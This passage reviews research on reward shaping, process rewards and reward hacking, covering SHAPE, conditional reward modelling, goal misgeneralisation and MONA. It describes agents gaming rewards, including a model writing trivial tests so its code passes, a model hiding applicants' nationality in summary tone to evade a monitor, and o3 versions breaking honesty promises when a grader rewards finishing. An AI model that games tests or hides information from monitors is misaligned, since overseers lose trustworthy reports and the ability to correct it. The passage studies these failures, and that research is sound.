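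Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, start from potential-based shaping and deliberately give up its guarantee. They divide an answer into segments at points where the model is especially uncertain about the next token. At each boundary, they make the model give a final answer almost immediately, several times over. The share of correct answers is the potential. It therefore measures whether the model could answer now, which can differ from its chance of success if it kept reasoning. Each segment then receives

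final reward + α × [γΦ(next boundary) − Φ(present boundary)]

The factor γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. If a segment raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.8, the difference in brackets is 0.30 for a very short segment and 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 for a long one. If the potential rises from 0 to 0.3, the difference is again 0.30 for a very short segment, but 0.27 for a long one. The penalty for length is therefore mild early on, when the model is still looking for an approach, and larger once it is close to an answer.

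Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a variable γ can change the best policy. They want this change because the original reward is the same for long and short correct answers. Instead of policy invariance, they prove that every correct answer earns more than every wrong one if α is below 0.5. With their α of 0.3, a correct answer earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3.

The table shows average accuracy and answer length on five mathematics tests. MRT is an earlier progress bonus. Ai and colleagues suspect that it rewards models for recovering from difficulties the models themselves created.

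| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE improved accuracy by about three points over GRPO and shortened answers by 23% to 32%. MRT achieved more than half of this reduction in length without a length penalty, so the variable γ explains only part of it. When Ai and colleagues let γ fall as low as 0.7, the model avoided the penalty by cutting its reasoning short, and its performance collapsed.

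Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, keep γ at 1 and stay closer to the original formula. Their method, conditional reward modelling, predicts a number h for each step. This is the chance that the step makes the first fatal mistake, assuming that all earlier steps were sound. The chance that the answer is still sound after t steps is then

S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

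The potential is the logarithm of S, so the reward for each step is log(1 − h). For three steps with h values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the rewards are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051. They add up to −0.380, which is the logarithm of the final S, 0.684. Padding with extra steps can't raise the total because no step's reward can be above zero.

The step rewards have the potential-based form, but in the main experiments they replace the task reward. The program never checks a final answer, and it doesn't set the potential to zero at the end. Setting it to zero would give every answer a total reward of zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from. The model therefore learns to maximise the reward model's estimate that its answer is correct. Because training doesn't include the task reward, policy invariance doesn't guarantee that the best policy under the step rewards is also best for the task.

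The estimate nevertheless worked well as a reward. The experimenters started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested the trained models on six sets of problems. Average accuracy was 48.5% with conditional rewards alone, 42.2% with the minimum rule and 36.9% with ordinary step scores. Checked answers alone gave 43.7%, and adding conditional rewards raised this to 49.7%. Differences on individual tests are less reliable. On a set of 30 competition problems, adding checked answers to conditional rewards lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

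With ordinary step scores, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the model filled its answers with repetition. Zhang and colleagues did not see this with conditional rewards. One plausible reason is that a repeated step could earn a positive score under the ordinary method but earns at most zero with conditional rewards.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without process rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, but abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, the developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking and needs a system for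 retraining the reward model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reward hacking also occurred with a model that scored the helpfulness of whole answers rather than individual steps. The language model could learn to earn high ratings while getting worse at complex reasoning, so the developers used no neural reward model for reasoning problems.

Later experiments support much of this reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found hacking in every run that relied only on step scores, and they also recommend retraining the reward model as the language model changes. But "inevitably" may be too strong. Setlur and colleagues improved two models with a fixed step scorer and final-answer rewards, and conditional rewards worked without checked answers. These experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has more than 600 billion, so a method that resists hacking in a short run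 on a small model may still fail on a larger model.

### Does the 1999 theorem make process rewards safe?

The theorem would apply to a language model's training if the program kept the task reward, added differences of a single potential, set that potential to zero at the end, and counted all later differences in each step's return. Learned scores could then be badly wrong without changing which answers are best. None of the methods tested here meets all these conditions. The sum and minimum rules don't use differences. SHAPE and the method of Setlur and colleagues credit each step with only its own difference, not later ones, and conditional reward modelling leaves the final estimate in the total.

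Group comparisons can break the guarantee even if the step rewards are sound. The one-step answers in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from a program that subtracted the group's average step score from every step. Suppose the average is 0.2 and two answers each have step scores totaling 0.6. A three-step answer then scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 = 0, and a six-step answer scores 0.6 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.6. The model can therefore raise its score by merging steps without changing the solution's wording. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by subtracting a per-token average, calculated over the maximum permitted length.

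Dividing by the spread of rewards within a group can also change the ranking. Suppose four answers have total step scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, and only the first and third are correct. Normalising the step scores and final rewards separately, each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, gives these results:

| Answer | Final reward, normalised | Step scores, normalised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
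| 1, correct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, wrong | −1 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 3, correct | 1 | −1.41 | −0.41 |
| 4, wrong | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A difference of 0.02 in the step scores now outweighs the difference between right and wrong, so training encourages the second answer and discourages the third. Dividing the combined reward by a single number would have kept the correct answers ahead. The distortion isn't always harmful. Cheng and colleagues tested a version that normalises the two parts separately, and it performed about as well as the others for the first 150 steps.

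The theorem also covers only optimal policies, and most of the models in these experiments were far from optimal, since they failed around half of the test problems on average. In the run with the minimum rule and no checked answers, the model was most useful before step 270. The step scores kept rising after its real accuracy had fallen, so a designer who looked only at those scores would have kept training.

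## Can an agent come to prize a subgoal for itself, or prepare an exploit in advance?

Bonuses and step scores misdirect agents because a designer has added them to the task reward. Learned values can also misdirect an agent, even when the task reward is its only reward. They can keep the agent pursuing a subgoal that no longer leads to reward, and they can reinforce early steps whose only use is to make cheating possible later.

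### When the goal stops paying

Suppose the corridor agent has learned the true values, and the designer then removes the reward for entering cell 6, so every true value becomes 0. With one-step TD learning at a learning rate of 0.1, this change spreads back as slowly as the original reward did. The table shows the agent's estimates after it has walked to the end ten more times.

| Cell | 5 | 4 | 3 (doorway) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
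|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward is removed | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 |
| After ten unrewarded trips | 0.349 | 0.662 | 0.753 | 0.720 | 0.655 | 0.590 |

The cells nearest the goal lose their value first, so the doorway now has the highest value in the corridor. An agent that always steps to the neighbouring cell with the higher value would walk to the doorway and then go back and forth between it and cell 2. Each unrewarded visit lowers those two values by only about 1%. The agent returns to the doorway because its value, 0.753, is an out-of-date forecast of the reward at the end, not because the agent likes the doorway for its own sake, as someone watching might conclude. Further learning will eventually bring that value down to 0.

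An agent that plans with a model doesn't have this problem. It can correct every value after one unrewarded arrival, as with prioritised sweeping. But it needs more computation, because it has to work through the consequences of its actions instead of looking up a stored number.

Psychologists use a similar test on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. As Drummond and Niv (2024) explain, a rat that presses in order to get the food should now press less. If past rewards have made pressing a habit, the rat should keep pressing. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, propose that the brain has both kinds of system and relies on whichever is less uncertain. The habit system is simpler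 to compute, while the other uses experience more flexibly and efficiently.

Designers often stop training an artificial agent before they put it to use. Its stored values and habits then stay the same, no matter how often the doorway leads nowhere.

### Collecting keys with nothing left to open

A subgoal can also stop being useful when the environment changes but the reward stays the same. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using mazes with keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it and uses up one key to open each chest it reaches. It gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys in the test mazes were useless.

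The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it got stuck trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests unopened for the rest of the episode. Its average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training. The paper doesn't report how many surplus keys the agent collected, so the size of the error is less clear than its direction.

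One explanation is that the agent learned to value keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was worth roughly the reward for one chest, slightly discounted for the time taken to reach it. A network that gave this value to every key would have made no mistakes in training. Langosco and colleagues add that keys are easier to learn about than chests, because the agent comes across keys more often than it earns a reward.

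The agent may also have no preference for keys. "Collect every key" and "collect the keys you need" lead to the same behaviour when the agent needs every key, so training did not favour one rule over the other. Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known problem in inferring people's goals from their behaviour, where several goals can explain the same actions equally well.

In principle, the two explanations can be separated. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that an agent rewarded for keys as well as chests would collect keys slightly too early even in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests. A real preference for keys should therefore be detectable in training. Langosco and colleagues didn't test for this, since they only needed to show that some plausible mistaken goal fitted the behaviour. The agent's attempts to reach the displayed keys suggest something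 cruder than a plan, perhaps a habit of moving towards anything that looks like a key.

Another of their experiments makes it harder to attribute such behavior to stored values. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The agent learned with PPO, which trains both a policy and a value function, so the experimenters could compare the two. The value function gave its highest values to positions just in front of the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The policy had learned to move right, not to stay where the value function was highest. An agent that collects useless keys may likewise have a policy that doesn't match its value function.

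More varied training helps, which fits the idea that the agent had never needed to distinguish the two rules. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it. But ambiguity can't fully explain the error. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though training now penalised this. Networks apparently learn some rules more easily than others, and can keep using the easier ones despite some contrary evidence.

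The 2025 paper proposes training the agent to minimize its worst-case regret, which is the largest shortfall from the best possible return on any level. Suppose one maze in a hundred has surplus keys, and collecting them all reduces the return there by a third. The average return falls by only about 0.3%, which training could easily fail to correct, but the worst-case regret is a third of the best possible return. The method still needs some mazes with surplus keys, so the designer has to think of including them.

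### Value that flows back from cheating

Even when TD learning passes value back to earlier steps correctly, it can reinforce the wrong steps, because it passes back any reward, including reward the agent obtained by cheating.

For example, suppose a robot has to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step, with no discounting. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall. If the robot pushes in one box in 6 steps, it earns 0.94. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes in a total of 19 steps and earn 1.81. The steps towards the camera bring no reward themselves, but value from the later rewards propagates back to them, so the robot learns to take them.

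Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use the term "multi-step reward hacking" for preparing an exploit in advance. Such an exploit needs at least two steps. It is harder to spot than looping around a doorway or flipping a brick, because each step may look harmless and an early step can disable the check on a later one.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), stops the agent from learning through this backward flow. It trains each step only on

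immediate reward + overseer's approval of the step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule, but the estimate must not depend on what happened after the step.

In the box example, suppose the overseer approves each step according to the reward the robot could still earn by honest work. A step towards the box leaves 5 more steps, so its score is −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. A step towards the camera leaves 7, so its score is −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The robot learns to go to the box, although the overseer may never have thought of blocking the camera.

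### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they built to allow multi-step cheating. In each of the two language-model environments, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first.

The first environment was a programming task for a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program, and the program's reward depended on passing those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it much. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test was a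 list already sorted, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later in training, programs returned a constant. Rewards were high, but the programs did badly on better tests that the model never saw. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. It also tried easy tests during training, but it had no incentive to keep writing them.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The data were biased so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each decision earned a reward of 1 or −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit by learning to hide nationality in the tone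 of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. When the experimenters swapped only the nationalities, this model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its score.

In one run of this experiment, the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model received reward for mentioning nationality. The model still hid it, so the penalty probably didn't teach the model to be secretive. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and therefore explored subtler ways of passing the information on.

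The third environment was the box-pushing task on a 4 × 4 grid, where the experimenters could vary the horizon, meaning the number of steps over which the agent was trained to maximize reward. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box. It blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. With random errors in the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons. When MONA training started from an agent that always cheated, the agent unlearned the cheating in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. This is good evidence that MONA changes the incentive and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the trick.

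These results also bear on step-by-step rewards for language models. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning received a reward at every step in all three environments and still learned to cheat, because training also credited each step with the rewards that came later. Scoring each step doesn't prevent a multi-step cheat if earlier steps still get credit for the final reward.

### An overseer's judgement and a potential

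Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping, and the connection to potentials is close. Suppose an agent receives a potential-based shaping reward but looks only one step ahead. It picks the action with the highest

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The last term is the same for every action, so the agent's choice depends only on r + γΦ(s′). This is MONA with γΦ(s′) as the approval.

Over a full episode, however, the shaping rewards from the same potential cancel, and the agent ends up with the policy that is best for the task reward. In the box example, any potential shifts the returns of the honest and cheating routes by the same amount, so cheating stays ahead by 0.87. This policy invariance holds even when the best policy under the given reward is a cheat. MONA deliberately gives up this invariance. The overseer's judgement does not cancel, so it can rule out the cheat.

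The drawback is that the overseer's mistakes don't cancel either, so poor approval changes what the agent finally does, whereas a poor potential only slows learning. With the corridor potential of 0.5 in cells 3 to 5 and 0 elsewhere, an ordinary agent can still learn the whole route because value spreads back from the goal. A one-step agent needs informative approval at every step, but in cell 0 it gets 0 for stepping in either direction, so it has no reason to move towards the doorway.

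Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under that policy. They also prove that approval based on an expert's values gives a policy at least as good as the expert's. MONA can therefore improve on imitation, but only by choosing the best next step as if the expert will take over afterwards.

Approval can be calculated automatically by letting another agent finish the task and measuring the reward it gets. Many process reward models get their labels this way. When the experimenters tried this on the loan task, with a fixed model making the final decision, the cheating came back. The model in training learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, and the fixed model's decisions depended on that tone. The resulting high reward counted as approval of the summary. A person forecasting the reward could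 make the same mistake if they didn't consider how the agent would get it.

### Plans that nobody foresees

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why its early steps are useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of it. In Go, such disapproval would only make the agent play worse, because the reward for winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward is faulty, a surprising plan that scores well may be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

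For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommend improving monitoring first instead of using MONA, because people could still detect and correct most cheating. They see MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. But they warn that training against a monitor can teach a capable agent to evade it, as the loan task suggests.

MONA also does not prevent several kinds of cheating. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, since this takes only one step. An agent can gain approval by making a bad step look good. It can also stumble on the first part of a cheat and then learn to complete it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but not that the agent will never influence them. They cite an earlier objection from Richard Ngo that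 a model trained on single steps could still learn to plan ahead internally.

The only published follow-up among these sources, Heath's small study *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), used the data released with the original paper to confirm the result for the box-pushing task with PPO. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA led to cheating in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. The study checks the original numbers but doesn't independently repeat the training.

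Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples. This overseer estimated the chances of honest success and of cheating, and based its approval of each step on the difference. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that rarely succeeds has little opportunity to cheat, so it is still unclear whether a learned overseer can make MONA both safe and useful.

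### Working for the grader

The agents described so far cheated without any concept of a reward. A language model can reason about what the program that scores it will reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. The racing boat that circled in a lagoon was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides not to fake its test results because a grader would probably detect it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

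In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a coding task.

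| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, versions from later in training also sided more with the grader on coding style, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. The method keeps the grader's preference out of the prompt, where the models might recognise it as a test.

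The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both results could be right if the effect depends on the amount or kind of training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one possible pressure, task variety, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task. Training has at most 100 chances to reinforce a trick that works on only one kind, but up to 1,000 chances to reinforce the habit of working out what the grader checks. In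 the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at the start.

None of this work compares training with and without rewards for subgoals, so it can't show whether such rewards make a model more likely to work for its grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues' measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim. The maze experiment had a similar limitation, since it couldn't show whether the agent wanted keys.

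The two lines of research suggest different answers about whether more varied training helps. Varied training taught the CoinRun agent to go for the coin, because running to the end of the level no longer earned the reward. But a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards scores well in every environment, so adding more environments doesn't train it to stop.
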